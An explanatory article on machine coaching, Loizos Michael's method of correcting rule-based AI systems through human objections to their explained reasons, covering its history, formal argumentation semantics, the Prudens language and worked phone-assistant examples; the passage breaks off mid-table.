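# Machine coaching: correcting symbolic AI systems by human advice instead of retraining

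## What machine coaching is and where it came from

Machine coaching is a method for correcting an AI system that acts on explicit if-then rules. A person asks the system why it made a decision and objects to one of its reasons in a sentence. The system stores the objection as a new rule, which overrides any old rule that conflicts with it. Loizos Michael, a computer scientist at the Open University of Cyprus, developed the method in the late 2010s. The idea goes back to a 1958 proposal by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, for a program that people could improve just by telling it things.

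Michael's example in *Machine Coaching* (2019) is a phone assistant that manages incoming calls. One Tuesday it silences a call, and the owner later asks why. The assistant answers that the call came on a Tuesday at 11:30 in the morning, while the owner was in a meeting, and that under its rules these facts meant it may not interrupt. The owner objects, "You may interrupt me when my spouse calls!" The assistant looks up the spouse's number and stores a rule that a call from that number may interrupt. From then on, the spouse's calls ring during meetings, at the low volume that another rule sets for working hours.

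The owner in this exchange is the *coach*, the person who questions the system's decisions and gives it advice. A coach can be an expert in the field or, as here, an ordinary user. *Advice* is a reason, stated as a rule or an objection to a rule, that leads the system to add or remove knowledge. A *rule* is an if-then statement whose conclusion holds by default, so another rule can override it. The *context* is the facts the system has about one situation, such as the day, the hour, the calendar entry and the caller's number. The *policy* is all the rules, plus the priorities that settle which of two conflicting rules applies, and it determines what the system concludes and does.

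The phone assistant began with a policy of six rules. Four of them together silenced the phone: a weekday is not a day off; an owner whose day is not a day off is at work between nine and five; the assistant may not interrupt an owner who is at work and in a meeting; and when it may not interrupt, it turns the ringing off. A fifth rule forbids interruptions between midnight and six. The new rule takes priority over both rules that forbid interruptions, so the condition for turning the ringing off no longer holds when the spouse calls. The rule that turns the ringing off is itself unchanged. The spouse's calls now also ring at three in the morning, which the owner may or may not have wanted. Michael does not treat advice as infallible, and the owner could correct this behavior with another piece of advice.

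A *coaching round* is one such cycle of decision, explanation, advice and revision. Michael pointed out in *ERCIM News* in 2023 that the coach can start a round even when the decision was correct. A decision has *functional validity* if it is correct and *structural validity* if the system made it for the correct reasons, and a decision can have the first without the second. The coach can keep asking for explanations, and the system breaks each reason down into simpler ones, until the coach finds something wrong or missing.

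In a second incident, the same phone rings loudly during a weekend work trip abroad. According to the assistant's explanation, it had registered the Saturday, the trip and the foreign location but could not conclude that the owner was at work. The owner replies that being abroad on a work trip counts as being at work. This rule conflicts with no other rule, so it needs no priority. Turning such sentences into rules is a separate task, and Ioannou and Michael (2024), in *A Coachable Parser of Natural Language Advice*, built a program for it. The program takes conditional sentences in ordinary language, and a person can also build up its translation rules by coaching.

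### Rules and weights

A rule-based system stores its knowledge as separate statements that a person can read. To reach a decision, the program compares the conditions of its rules with the context, adds the conclusions of the matching rules to its facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows. The list of rules it used is the explanation. A neural network stores its knowledge in numbers called weights, often billions of them. It receives an image or a text as a row of numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, sums the results and passes them through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. No single weight represents a concept such as "spouse" or "meeting". Networks do form intermediate concepts during training, but, as Michael notes, these need not match the concepts people use. A person who asks for a reason may therefore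 not get one in familiar terms that they could object to.

Retraining a network means changing its weights, usually by gradient descent. The trainer collects examples of the desired output, or a reward signal that scores the network's behaviour, and defines a loss L(w), a number that depends on the weights w and rises as the outputs get worse. The algorithm then computes the gradient, ∇L(w), which lists how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w_new = w_old − η∇L(w_old), where η sets the size of the step, and repeats the procedure, typically thousands of times, on fresh batches of examples. To get the spouse's calls through, a trainer would supply many examples of such calls ringing. The steps would change many weights at once, including some that other decisions depend on, so the trainer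 would have to test the network to find out what else had changed.

### The Advice Taker

McCarthy presented his proposal in November 1958 at a symposium in Teddington, England, and the paper, *Programs with Common Sense*, appeared in the proceedings the next year. Programs at the time consisted of commands. McCarthy wanted a program, which he called the Advice Taker, that would store its knowledge as declarative sentences in a formal language and deduce what to do. In his example, the program is told that he is at his desk, that his car is at home, and that people can walk short distances and drive longer ones. It should then deduce that, to get to the airport, he should walk to the car and drive. A user would change the program's behaviour by telling it more about the situation or the goal, and would need to know little or nothing about how it worked inside.

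In a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy and Minsky described work on the Advice Taker, a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences, and on a new programming language to write it in. The language, Lisp, became one of the most influential in the field, but most of the Advice Taker was never built. McCarthy had advertised that the program would hold its heuristics, the hints that steer a search for a solution, as declarative sentences. Almost forty years later, in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he wrote that neither he nor anyone else had been able to start on this.

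McCarthy did work out a standard for judging whether a body of knowledge can take advice at all. *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) calls a formalism elaboration tolerant to the extent that people can conveniently modify the facts expressed in it when circumstances change, without starting all over. His test case is the old puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The usual computer treatment, proposed by Saul Amarel, reduces each situation to three digits for the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. A program simple enough to be a student exercise then searches the 32 combinations for a path from 331 to 000. If the puzzle is changed so that there is one oar on each bank and a boat carrying two people needs both, a human reader can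 take in the new facts and carry on, but the programmer has to rebuild the representation because the three digits can't record where the oars are.

McCarthy lists about twenty additions of this sort and asks for a logical language in which people can make them by adding sentences. One of his own versions comes close to allowing this for the oars. It includes a sentence stating that a group that crosses ends up on the other bank unless something is abnormal about the crossing. Apart from the facts about where the oars are, the new information then takes one more sentence: a crossing is abnormal if the group has more people than the boat has oars. The old sentence stays unchanged but no longer yields its conclusion in the new case. Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic when added information can cancel a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. McCarthy held that elaboration tolerance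 clearly requires nonmonotonic reasoning.

McCarthy also gave an example of the wrong way to correct a program. Suppose one of the missionaries is Jesus, who can walk across the water beside the boat. The formalisation limits the size of a crossing group with the condition 0 < |group| < 3. A programmer can accommodate Jesus by rewriting this as 0 < |group \ {Jesus}| < 3, which counts everyone in the group except him. The edit works, but the programmer has to find the right sentence and know its exact form. McCarthy called this "education by brain surgery", and Michael has since used the phrase for what the Advice Taker was meant to avoid.

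The same choice arises with the phone assistant. A learning program that recorded the owner repeatedly accepting the spouse's calls could rewrite the existing ringing rule so that, when interrupting is not allowed, it turns the ringing off for any call that is not from the spouse. Michael objects that policies which grow this way soon become unwieldy and unreadable, whereas the rule that came from the owner's advice leaves all six original rules unchanged.

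McCarthy did not think he had met his own standard. Changing the number of missionaries from three to four takes one sentence in English. In ordinary logic, adding a statement that there are four contradicts the existing statement that there are three, and McCarthy conceded that for the time being this change took "minor brain surgery". His formalism made it easy to add information that agreed with what the program already contained, but had no built-in way to resolve contradictions.

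### Expert systems and the bottleneck

Few people tried to build advice-taking programs before the late 1970s, when expert systems gave them a practical reason to. An expert system is a program meant to encode a specialist's knowledge. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built the best-known early one, MYCIN, at Stanford in the 1970s. It used several hundred if-then rules to identify the bacteria causing an infection and recommend antibiotics.

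Randall Davis, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a program called TEIRESIAS so that physicians could correct MYCIN without going through a programmer. The physician ran a consultation and, if the conclusion looked wrong, asked for the chain of rules behind it. The physician then traced the chain back to a mistaken or missing rule and typed a correction in restricted English. TEIRESIAS translated the correction into MYCIN's notation and showed the physician the result for approval. It also compared the new rule with existing rules of the same kind. If most of those included a condition that the new rule lacked, the program asked whether the physician had left it out by mistake. TEIRESIAS then ran the case again.

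That is very nearly a round of machine coaching, some forty years early, but it differs in three ways. MYCIN attached a numerical certainty to each rule and combined the numbers for and against each hypothesis, so a new rule only shifted the balance. In Michael's machine coaching, it would override the rules it conflicted with. The physician could also rewrite an old rule, which counts as surgery by McCarthy's standard. Finally, Davis had no theory of how many corrections would be enough.

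Even with better editing tools, getting knowledge into the system remained the larger difficulty. By 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the Stanford work, was describing it as the field's bottleneck. It took long interviews between specialists and programmers, and specialists cannot put everything they know into words. McCarthy remarks that even mathematicians and stockbrokers, who work purely with symbols, cannot verbalise all their skills. Keeping the rules correct afterwards was no easier. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to configure computer orders. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that it had grown to 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that it was becoming harder to change. The same maintenance problem led Australian researchers to devise a method called ripple-down rules for a medical laboratory. *Some Expert Systems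 Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes expert systems as "brittle", meaning that they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers first had in mind, though often very impressive in their own domains.

### The Advice Taker 2.0

AI researchers kept using human advice after the field turned to learning from data. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Advice Taker and lists several decades of methods in which experts guide a learning algorithm. Some methods use advice to shape the reward in reinforcement learning, and others use it to select features or set a model's initial structure. Many take the advice as simple if-then clauses, convert these into the model's own representation and use them as constraints on learning. In all of these methods, as Natarajan and colleagues describe them, the AI makes the decision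 and the human input guides it towards a better solution. After the conversion, the adviser often has no separate statement left to inspect or withdraw.

Michael returned to McCarthy's version, in which the advice remains a sentence. *The Advice Taker 2.0* (Michael, 2017), a paper for a London symposium on commonsense reasoning, presented coaching as a way to build the machine McCarthy had imagined, and the 2019 paper extended the theory. Michael's later paper, *From a Neural-Symbolic Means to the Inductive-Instructional End*, listed what McCarthy had left unspecified: how a program incorporates advice over time, how it handles conflicting advice, and what counts as success.

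Michael proposed incorporating advice one rule at a time. The system can start with no rules, and each round adds a rule that the coach found missing or removes one that the coach rejects. A newer rule takes priority over the older ones it contradicts. To compute conclusions, he borrowed from formal argumentation, a branch of logic in which the facts and rules that lead to a conclusion form an argument, and arguments can defeat one another. The system can then handle a clash like the one over the fourth missionary routinely. The later rule wins wherever it applies, and the earlier one stays in the policy for other contexts.

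Michael's proposal differs most from ordinary machine learning in its criterion of success. Ordinary machine learning usually scores a system against a list of correct answers. Michael asks for conformance, which means that the coach has no further objection to the system's decisions and reasons in all but a small fraction of the contexts it is likely to meet. The system does not have to predict what the coach would say.

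The name reflects the role Michael wanted people to have, that of a coach who gives the machine reasons and gets reasons back. In most machine learning, he argued, people had become data annotators, who label examples without explaining the labels or learning how the machine will use them. Machine teaching, an existing approach that makes it easier for non-specialists to train models, still treated the machine as a black box. Michael placed machine coaching between programming and machine learning. In his later paper, he explained the distinction in terms of why a system accepts what it learns. It accepts what it learns by induction because its own experience supports it, and what it learns by instruction in deference to someone else.

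Because the system defers to its coach, conformance is relative to that coach. Michael acknowledged that a user who coaches away a bias the system acquired from data replaces it with a different bias, closer to the user's own preferences and beliefs. He also had not yet measured how hard coaching is. He hypothesized that objecting to a displayed reason is easier than composing rules from scratch, citing psychological work by Hugo Mercier, who found that people are lazy when they produce arguments alone and demanding when they judge the arguments of others. He left the experiment for later. He intended coaching for repetitive everyday tasks in which preferences vary a great deal from user to user, people can put their reasons into words, and a mistaken action has no critical consequences.

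## Writing the starting rules

Coaching can begin with an empty policy, but then the owner of a phone assistant would have to teach it what a working day is. Michael's assistant instead starts with six rules from its developer. How the developer writes them matters later, because an owner can object only to steps that the rules spell out.

### The formal language

The basic unit of Michael's language is the *atom*, a statement such as "at work" that can be true or false. A *literal* is an atom or its negation, and an atom conflicts with its negation. A *context* is a set of literals, no two of which conflict. A *rule* has a *body*, a list of literals joined by "and", and a *head*, a single literal. When every literal in the body holds, the rule supports its head. Two rules conflict when their heads conflict.

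The priorities in a policy form a relation, written ≻, where r ≻ s means rule r overrides rule s. Priorities exist only between conflicting rules. No rule has priority over itself, and two rules cannot have priority over each other. The writer may leave a conflicting pair unranked.

The developer's six rules are:

| Rule | Body (all must hold) | Head |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | the day is Monday to Friday | not day off |
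| r2 | the time is 9 am to 5 pm; not day off | at work |
| r3 | the time is midnight to 6 am | not may interrupt |
| r4 | at work; in a meeting | not may interrupt |
| r5 | at work | set the ringing volume low |
| r6 | not may interrupt; there is a call | disable ringing |

The word "not" is stricter here than in ordinary speech. For r2 to apply, a fact or a rule must establish that the day is not a day off. Having no evidence of a day off isn't enough. On a Saturday, r1 does not apply, so the system reaches no conclusion about whether the owner is off, and r2 does not apply either. That is why the assistant could not infer that its owner was at work during the weekend trip.

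### A call on a Tuesday morning

The call that the assistant silenced came at 11:30 on a Tuesday, during a meeting. Four facts in the context matter: it is a weekday, the time is between nine and five, the owner is in a meeting, and there is a call. Rule r1 gives "not day off" from the first fact, and r2 combines that with the time to give "at work". Because the owner is in a meeting, r4 gives "not may interrupt". Because there is a call, r6 then gives "disable ringing", so the phone stays silent. The night-time rule, r3, is not used.

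Michael requires an *argument* to be minimal, which means that its conclusion would no longer follow if any of its facts or rules were missing. Leaving aside the facts, which are arguments for themselves, the Tuesday call produces five arguments:

| Conclusion | Rules in the argument |
|---|---|
| Not day off | r1 |
| At work | r1, r2 |
| Not may interrupt | r1, r2, r4 |
| Set the ringing volume low | r1, r2, r5 |
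| Disable ringing | r1, r2, r4, r6 |

The reason that the assistant gave its owner for the silence is the third of these arguments, with the facts it starts from.

The table also shows the assistant concluding both that it should set the volume low and that it should disable ringing. A person would see these as competing instructions, but they don't conflict in the formal language because neither is the negation of the other. This is harmless here, since a phone with its ringer off is silent at any volume. If a developer wants two such actions to exclude each other, the policy has to state that explicitly.

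### When arguments clash

None of the six rules conflicts with another, so the Tuesday call involves no dispute. Disputes begin when someone adds exceptions, so Michael had to decide which arguments can attack which others. He took four settings from ASPIC+, Henry Prakken's general framework for building arguments out of rules, and presented them as one workable combination among others. He did not defend each setting separately, but each can be justified by how coaching works.

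Facts cannot be disputed. If the owner has marked the Tuesday as a day off and the assistant receives this as a fact, the fact defeats r1 whatever the priorities are. Advice consists of rules, so it cannot correct a wrong calendar entry or a faulty sensor. A false fact therefore goes unchallenged and affects every conclusion based on it, which matters more when a neural network supplies the facts.

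Any rule can be overridden by another, because a developer cannot foresee each owner's exceptions, and owners could not add exceptions to a rule that always held. ASPIC+ also has strict rules, which have no exceptions, but Michael left these out. A developer who wants a limit that no later advice can remove therefore has to enforce it outside the policy.

An objection can target any intermediate conclusion of an argument as well as the final one. The owner may accept that calls should be silenced in meetings and still object, "But I wasn't at work." If that objection succeeds, it also defeats every conclusion that depended on "at work," including the low volume.

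Finally, the strength of an attack depends only on the last rule of the attacking argument, the one whose head contradicts the target. The writer therefore has to rank only pairs of rules that contradict each other directly. Judging an argument by its weakest rule instead would require comparisons between rules on unrelated subjects, such as weekdays and meetings, which Michael's priority relation doesn't contain. The drawback of using only the last rule is that a long and doubtful chain of reasoning counts for as much as its final step.

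Suppose one argument concludes a literal, and another argument contains a rule s whose head conflicts with that literal. The first argument attacks the second on s if the literal is a fact, or if s does not have priority over the first argument's last rule.

### The grounded model

Once the system has identified which arguments attack which, it has to determine which to accept. Michael uses what logicians call the *grounded model*. To compute it, the system accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then discards every argument that an accepted one attacks. Some of the remaining arguments may then have no attackers left, so the system accepts those too, and continues until a round changes nothing.

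Three extra rules, which are not in Michael's example, give the procedure something to do:

- h1: if the calendar lists a holiday, then public holiday
- h2: if public holiday, then day off (priority over r1)
- h3: if the listed holiday is a foreign one, then not public holiday (priority over h1)

Suppose the Tuesday is a national holiday but the owner is in a meeting anyway. The system uses h1 and h2 to build an argument for "day off". This argument attacks all five arguments in the table, since each of them contains r1. They cannot attack it in return, because h2 has priority over r1. The system therefore accepts the holiday argument in the first round and discards the other five. The phone rings at its usual volume during the meeting, which gives the owner a mistake to correct through coaching.

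Now suppose the calendar lists a holiday in another country. The argument from h3 attacks the holiday argument on its first step, h1, and nothing attacks h3. The system accepts "not public holiday" and discards the argument for a day off. The five original arguments have lost their only attacker, so the system restores them in the next round, and the phone is silent again. This effect comes from the order in which the arguments defeat one another, since no rule mentions both foreign holidays and ringing.

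Some other definitions of acceptance allow several rival models of the same situation. Michael prefers the grounded definition because it always yields exactly one model, which fits psychological evidence that people reason from a single intended interpretation, and because a program can compute that model in time polynomial in the number of arguments.

### Listing rules instead of arguments

The second reason needs a qualification, because the number of arguments can be enormous. For example, a policy might reach its final conclusion in twenty steps, with two alternative rules for each step, both of which apply. An argument for that conclusion uses one rule at each step, so these 40 rules produce 2²⁰ arguments, more than a million. Each further step adds two rules and doubles the number of arguments. Any program that lists the accepted arguments one by one needs exponential time in such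 cases, because the list itself is exponentially long.

Michael avoids this by listing the rules that occur in accepted arguments, which in the example means 40 rules instead of a million arguments. He proves (Theorem 4.1) that the accepted arguments are exactly those that can be built from the context and the listed rules.

This needs proof because someone could join half of one accepted argument to half of another, making an argument that the grounded model had never accepted. The proof relies on attacks targeting individual rules. Suppose something attacks the joined argument on a rule r. Since r is on the list, it also occurs in some accepted argument, so the same attack applies to that argument. Some other accepted argument defeats the attacker, which defends the joined argument too, so the procedure accepts it.

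Theorem 4.2 adds that a program can find the list in time polynomial in the size of the policy and the context, without ever writing out the arguments. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start from the facts and apply every rule that fits, ignoring conflicts, until nothing new follows. This gives a graph of all the literals and rules that could play a part.
2. Mark the facts.
3. Delete every literal that conflicts with a marked one. Then delete every rule that can no longer complete an argument, because its head has gone or because nothing now supports one of its conditions.
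4. Mark each remaining rule whose conditions all carry marks and which has priority over every remaining rule that conflicts with it. Mark its head as well.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes, and return the marked rules.

In the foreign holiday case, the first pass marks h3 and "not public holiday". It cannot yet mark r1, because h2 is still in the graph and has priority. The second pass deletes "public holiday", which also removes h1 and h2. It then marks r1, because nothing left in the graph conflicts with it. Later passes mark r2, then r4 and r5, then r6.

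The algorithm is fast because every pass except the last marks or deletes something, and nothing can be marked or deleted twice. The number of passes is therefore at most one more than the total number of literals and rules, and each pass only compares pairs of rules. Michael also proves that no algorithm can take less than linear time. The algorithm can handle circular rules, such as one that infers "badge active" from "at work" and another that infers "at work" from "badge active".

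The assistant has to be fast because it must reach a decision while the phone is ringing, and during coaching it must recompute its conclusions after every piece of advice.

### Conflicts without a priority

Suppose the developer also wants urgent callers to get through and writes "if the same number has called three times in ten minutes, then may interrupt", but forgets to rank this rule against r4. On the third call during the Tuesday meeting, one argument concludes "may interrupt" and another "not may interrupt". Neither argument's last rule has priority over the other's, so the two arguments attack each other. Because each always has an attacker, the grounded model accepts neither, and the system abstains on whether it may interrupt.

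The system also abstains on whatever depends on the disputed point. The argument for disabling ringing contains r4, so it stays under attack too. "At work" and the low volume do not depend on r4, and the system accepts both. The phone therefore rings quietly.

Abstaining can still affect what happens, because it leaves the default in place. A phone rings unless something stops it, so it rings when the assistant reaches no conclusion about a call. If the assistant had to approve each call before it rang, the same gap in the priorities would have kept the phone silent. It helps to find out, for each action in a policy, what will happen if the system reaches no conclusion about it.

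Dietz, Kakas and Michael (2022), in *Argumentation*, allow a different response. In their framework, a conclusion is plausible if some set of arguments supports it and defends against all counter-arguments to that set. It is definite if also no such set supports the opposite conclusion. In one example, an assistant reads restaurant reviews. A middling overall score supports both a favourable and an unfavourable verdict, and they deliberately leave the two arguments unranked. The assistant can therefore end in a dilemma, with two plausible conclusions, and present the reasons for each. This suits a system that advises a person, but the cautious reading is easier to work with for a phone, which must either ring or not ring.

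The restaurant example also suggests that priorities between rules can come from an ordinary statement of preferences, though few people would think of it that way. The user says they prefer to avoid expensive restaurants but like good food. This ranks a complaint about cost above some of the arguments in favour of a restaurant, but not above praise for its food.

### Choosing concepts and conditions

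Because the developer named "at work" as a concept, the owner can correct it in one place. After the weekend trip, the owner's natural complaint is that a work trip abroad counts as being at work. The owner can add this as one new rule, which affects both r4 and r5. A rule reading "if the day is Monday to Friday, the time is nine to five and the owner is in a meeting, then not may interrupt" would also silence the Tuesday call, but without the "at work" concept the owner would have to correct the meeting rule and the volume rule separately.

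A developer should therefore name the concepts that owners use when they complain, especially those that several rules share. Ioannou and Michael do this in their parser for advice. The expert who coaches it first uses grammatical labels to define intermediate concepts for a simple declarative clause, a simple imperative clause and an action clause, then writes later rules in terms of these. The drawback of sharing is that a mistaken correction to "at work" also spreads to every rule that uses it.

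Rule length involves a trade-off between abstaining and making mistakes, which Markos, Thoma and Michael (2022) measured in simulation in *Machine Coaching with Proxy Coaches*. They generated 132 artificial target policies over 20 atoms and replaced the human coach with an algorithm that drew its advice from a decision tree. One version of the coach gave long rules that listed every condition on the path through the tree. Another gave short rules, cutting the path as much as it could without changing the tree's answer. With long rules, the learner was rarely wrong but stopped abstaining only gradually. With short rules, it covered more cases sooner but made more mistakes, though later advice corrected most of them. On contexts held back for evaluation, both learners ended up correct 93 percent of the time on average. The learner given long rules still abstained on 4 percent, while the one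 given short rules was wrong on 6 percent.

These were one-step policies without intermediate concepts, and no people took part, so the percentages are weak evidence about phones. The direction of the trade-off is still useful for writing starting rules. Where a missing conclusion is harmless and a wrong one does harm, extra conditions are worth adding. Otherwise, a short rule is a better start, because the coach can add exceptions later as separate rules. In the textbook example from Markos and colleagues, "birds fly" comes first, and "penguins do not fly" is added with higher priority.

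### General knowledge and personal preference

Michael distinguishes two roles for rules. Some help the system understand the situation, such as r1, which establishes that a Tuesday is not a day off. Others determine what it should do, such as a rule about whose calls may interrupt. Many users share most of the first kind of knowledge, so he would rather not make each of them supply it. He proposes that programs learn much of it from text, and that users then use coaching to correct whatever is wrong for them. He expects the two steps together to work better than either alone, but leaves the study that would test this to others or to future work.

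The boundary is hard to draw. Michael (2019) showed the six rules on a slide in *Acceptable Explanations through Machine Coaching*, a seminar at Imperial College London in November 2019, and asked how independent of the user each one was. Even r1 fails in Middle Eastern countries where Sunday is a working day, although a program could plausibly have learned it from the web. A night nurse would reject r2, and a doctor on call would reject r3. The slide also has a narrower version of r4, which forbids interruptions while the owner is giving a talk instead of during any meeting. This version is easier to defend for everyone, since few people want their phone to ring while they are speaking to an audience. Of the six, r6 looks safest because it mostly spells out what not interrupting means for a phone.

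The six starting rules don't have to be right for every owner. A rule that is right for most owners saves them the trouble of teaching it, and the rest can override it. Preferences that vary widely, such as whose calls matter, are better left out until the owner states them. Dietz and colleagues would also ask people at the outset for basic guidelines on moral and ethical behaviour, which the system would then refine in use.

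### Prudens

Vassilis Markos and Michael turned the formalism into a working language called Prudens, which Ioannou and Michael used for their parser. In its notation the six rules look roughly like this:

```
@Knowledge
R1 :: weekday implies -dayOff;
R2 :: nineToFive, -dayOff implies atWork;
R3 :: midnightToSix implies -mayInterrupt;
R4 :: atWork, inMeeting implies -mayInterrupt;
R5 :: atWork implies !lowVolume;
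R6 :: -mayInterrupt, call implies !disableRinging;
```

Each rule has a name, so an explanation can refer to it. A comma means "and", a minus sign means "not", and an exclamation mark labels an action, which may appear only in the head of a rule. In Markos and colleagues' sample policy, which is written in this style, later rules have higher priority, so a rule added at the end overrides the earlier ones it contradicts.

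Unlike Michael's 2019 language, Prudens allows variables. Ioannou and Michael's parser turns the sentence "If signs are blurry, activate ESP", meant for a car's traction control, into a rule with the body `blurry(X1), sign(X1), esp(X2)` and the head `!activate(X2)`. The first variable stands for anything that is both a sign and blurry, so one rule covers every sign the car will pass. In the 2019 language, the developer would need a separate atom for each sign.

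Writers can also call small JavaScript functions that return true or false, for instance to check whether a word is in a list. In the phone assistant, such a function could test whether the time is between nine and five. This is convenient, but a coach who only adds and removes rules cannot change the function itself. An owner who starts work at seven would have to override its result with another rule.

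The oddity about low volume and disabled ringing also occurs in Prudens. Ioannou and Michael's expert adds more specific translation rules for names, but the older, general rules still fire alongside them. The system detects no conflict because the two kinds of rule produce outputs that differ but don't negate each other. She has to declare a conflict explicitly before the new rules can replace the old ones.

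Michael chose the simple language for readability and does not claim that it is enough for reasoning about time and cause. His seminar slides use a richer notation for understanding stories, in which a shot causes a turkey to be dead from then on and an unloaded gun prevents the shot. The phone rules lack this notation and use only the facts at the time of each call, so a developer who wants the assistant to consider earlier calls must supply that history as a fact.

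## Running a round of coaching

A coaching round starts with a decision that the system has already made. After the Tuesday call, the owner asks, "Why did you disable ringing for a call today?" The owner doesn't say which call, so the assistant searches its records for a call that fits the question. It has to store the context of each call along with the decision, because the meeting is over by the time the owner asks, and the current facts would no longer lead the assistant to silence the phone.

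The assistant then finds the argument behind its decision and puts it into words. Michael compares this step to explanation-based generalization, a technique from the 1980s that extracts a general reason from a single example by keeping only the facts the conclusion depends on. The phone also had data on its location and whether it was moving, but the answer omits these facts because no rule in the argument used them. The owner's reply should also be general, such as "You may interrupt me when my spouse calls," because an objection about 11:30 on Tuesdays would not be useful on other days.

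The coach's reply does not have to contain the right decision. On Michael's seminar slides, a chess coach asks a pupil about a move, and the pupil answers that the game is in the opening and the aim is to control the centre. The coach replies that the pupil should protect any piece that comes under attack, which gives the pupil a reason to reconsider but leaves them to find a better move.

The coach also cannot write the advice beforehand. According to *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), the arguments in coaching depend on what the learner currently believes. *Argument-based machine learning*, an older method, instead attaches a reason to each training example, for instance that a bean is black because it is small.

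### The Tuesday call again

The owner's objection becomes rule r7: if a call comes from the spouse's number, the assistant may interrupt. This rule overrides the night-time rule (r3) and the meeting rule (r4). The assistant can check the revision by running the Tuesday call through the new policy.

Rules r1 and r2 still establish that the owner is at work. Rule r4 still supports "not may interrupt", but r7 now supports "may interrupt". The argument from r4 cannot attack the one from r7, because r7 has priority. The system therefore accepts "may interrupt" in its first pass and discards every argument that contains r4, including the one for disabling ringing. It keeps the argument for low volume, which depends on r5, so the phone rings quietly.

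Rerunning the call shows that the correction worked, but not what else it changed. Changing one fact at a time is a quick way to look for side effects. With a different caller, r7 does not apply and the phone stays silent, as it should. With the hour changed to 3 a.m. and the owner at home, r7 defeats r3 and the phone rings. It rings at its usual volume because nothing establishes that the owner is at work.

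If the owner doesn't want this, they can add a narrower exception, which Michael's example does not include. Under this new rule, r9, the assistant may not interrupt if there is a call from the spouse's number between midnight and six. As the newest rule, r9 overrides r7. At 3 a.m. nothing can now attack the argument from r9, so the system accepts it and discards the one from r7. Rule r6 then turns the ringing off.

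| Call | Six original rules | With r7 | With r7 and r9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse, Tuesday 11:30, in a meeting | silent | rings quietly | rings quietly |
| Colleague, Tuesday 11:30, in a meeting | silent | silent | silent |
| Spouse, 3 a.m., at home | silent | rings at usual volume | silent |
| Colleague, 3 a.m., at home | silent | silent | silent |

Restating r3 would have moved the old night-time rule above r7 and produced the same table. But if the owner had also taught the assistant to let calls from a parent's care home through at any hour, restating r3 would have overridden that advice too, whereas r9 affects only the spouse's calls.

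The 3 a.m. problem also shows how much a sentence of advice can leave open, though it leaves less open than behaviour does. Michael imagines an overseas trip on which the spouse often calls between midnight and six, nobody else calls at those hours, and the owner always answers. A program that learned from this record would be just as justified in dropping r3 altogether as in making an exception for the spouse. The owner's sentence at least makes clear that the exception is about the spouse.

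### The four objections

Michael's formal protocol is stricter than the phone dialogues, where the owner objects in whatever words come to mind. It assumes that the coach has a private policy, made up of rules and priorities, which the coach compares with the rules that the assistant reports as its reasons. The coach may then raise one of four objections. If several apply, the coach picks any one, and if none applies, the coach has no further advice for this context.

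| Objection | When the coach can raise it | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognized | The assistant used a rule that is not in the coach's policy | Removes the rule |
| Superfluous | The assistant listed a rule that contributes to none of its arguments | Removes the rule |
| Incomplete | The assistant left out a rule that the coach accepts in this context and that would contribute to an argument straight away | Adds the rule, ranked above the rules it conflicts with |
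| Indefensible | The coach has a counterargument to one of the assistant's arguments, and nothing the coach accepts attacks it | Adds the rules of the counterargument, ranked above the rules they conflict with |

A nurse who works nights would call r2 *unrecognized*. The assistant lowers the volume at eleven on a Tuesday morning and explains that she is at work because it is a weekday between nine and five. She objects that she has no such rule, and the assistant deletes it. This objection removes the rule from every context. If the owner with the spouse had called r4 unrecognized, everyone's calls would have started ringing during meetings.

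Suppose the assistant includes a *superfluous* rule in its explanation of the Tuesday silence, citing r3 along with r1, r2 and r4. The night-time rule, r3, has nothing to do with a call at 11:30 in the morning. If the owner objects to it, the protocol would have the assistant remove r3 from its policy, although the owner agrees with the rule and would have to teach it again after some night-time call. This should not come up in practice, because an assistant that reports exactly the rules in its accepted arguments lists only rules that contribute to an argument. The objection is meant for programs that add unnecessary rules to their explanations.

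The weekend trip is an example of an *incomplete* explanation. The owner's correction becomes r8: if abroad and on a work trip, then at work. When the assistant reruns the call, it uses r8 to infer "at work" from those two facts, then r5 to lower the volume. If the calendar also lists a meeting at that hour, r4 and r6 silence the phone. The owner asked only for a lower volume, but the annoyed colleagues would probably prefer silence.

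Because rule r8 has no condition on the time, the assistant now considers the owner to be at work for the whole trip, even at dinner and in bed, and keeps the volume low. If that is a nuisance, the owner can add another exception.

An incomplete explanation also limits the order in which a coach can fill gaps. The missing rule has to contribute to an argument at once, so its conditions must follow from the facts and rules the assistant has already reported. If the assistant had lacked both r8 and r5, the owner would have had to teach r8 first and r5 in a later round, because r5 requires "at work" and nothing would have established that without r8.

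The *indefensible* objection has no such limit, because the coach can give a whole counterargument at once. Suppose an assistant lacks the holiday rules h1 and h2 and assumes its owner is working on a public holiday. The owner can supply both rules in one objection, and h2 then overrides r1. The spouse's call is a simpler case, where the counterargument is a single rule, r7. The owner could also have reported r7 as a missing rule, because its conditions are facts, and the assistant would have made the same revision.

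The condition on counterarguments keeps coaches from raising objections they would themselves reject. A coach whose policy includes r9 cannot use r7 to object to a silent phone at 3 a.m., because r9 defeats r7.

All this requires more consistency than people usually have. Markos and colleagues note that human coaches have only approximate access to their own policy and cannot recite it on request, though they can react when someone challenges part of it. The researchers also expect coaches to tire over many rounds, or to suppress their natural reactions if an experimenter gives them a policy to teach. Michael's proof that coaching converges applies to coaches who follow the protocol.

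### The order of teaching

Both objections that add a rule rank it above everything it conflicts with. This works well for "birds fly" followed by "penguins do not fly". It goes wrong if the coach teaches the two rules in the opposite order. Suppose the system starts with no rules and knows, for each animal it meets, whether it is a bird and whether it is a penguin:

| Round | Animal | System's conclusion | Coach's advice | Ranking afterwards |
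|---|---|---|---|---|
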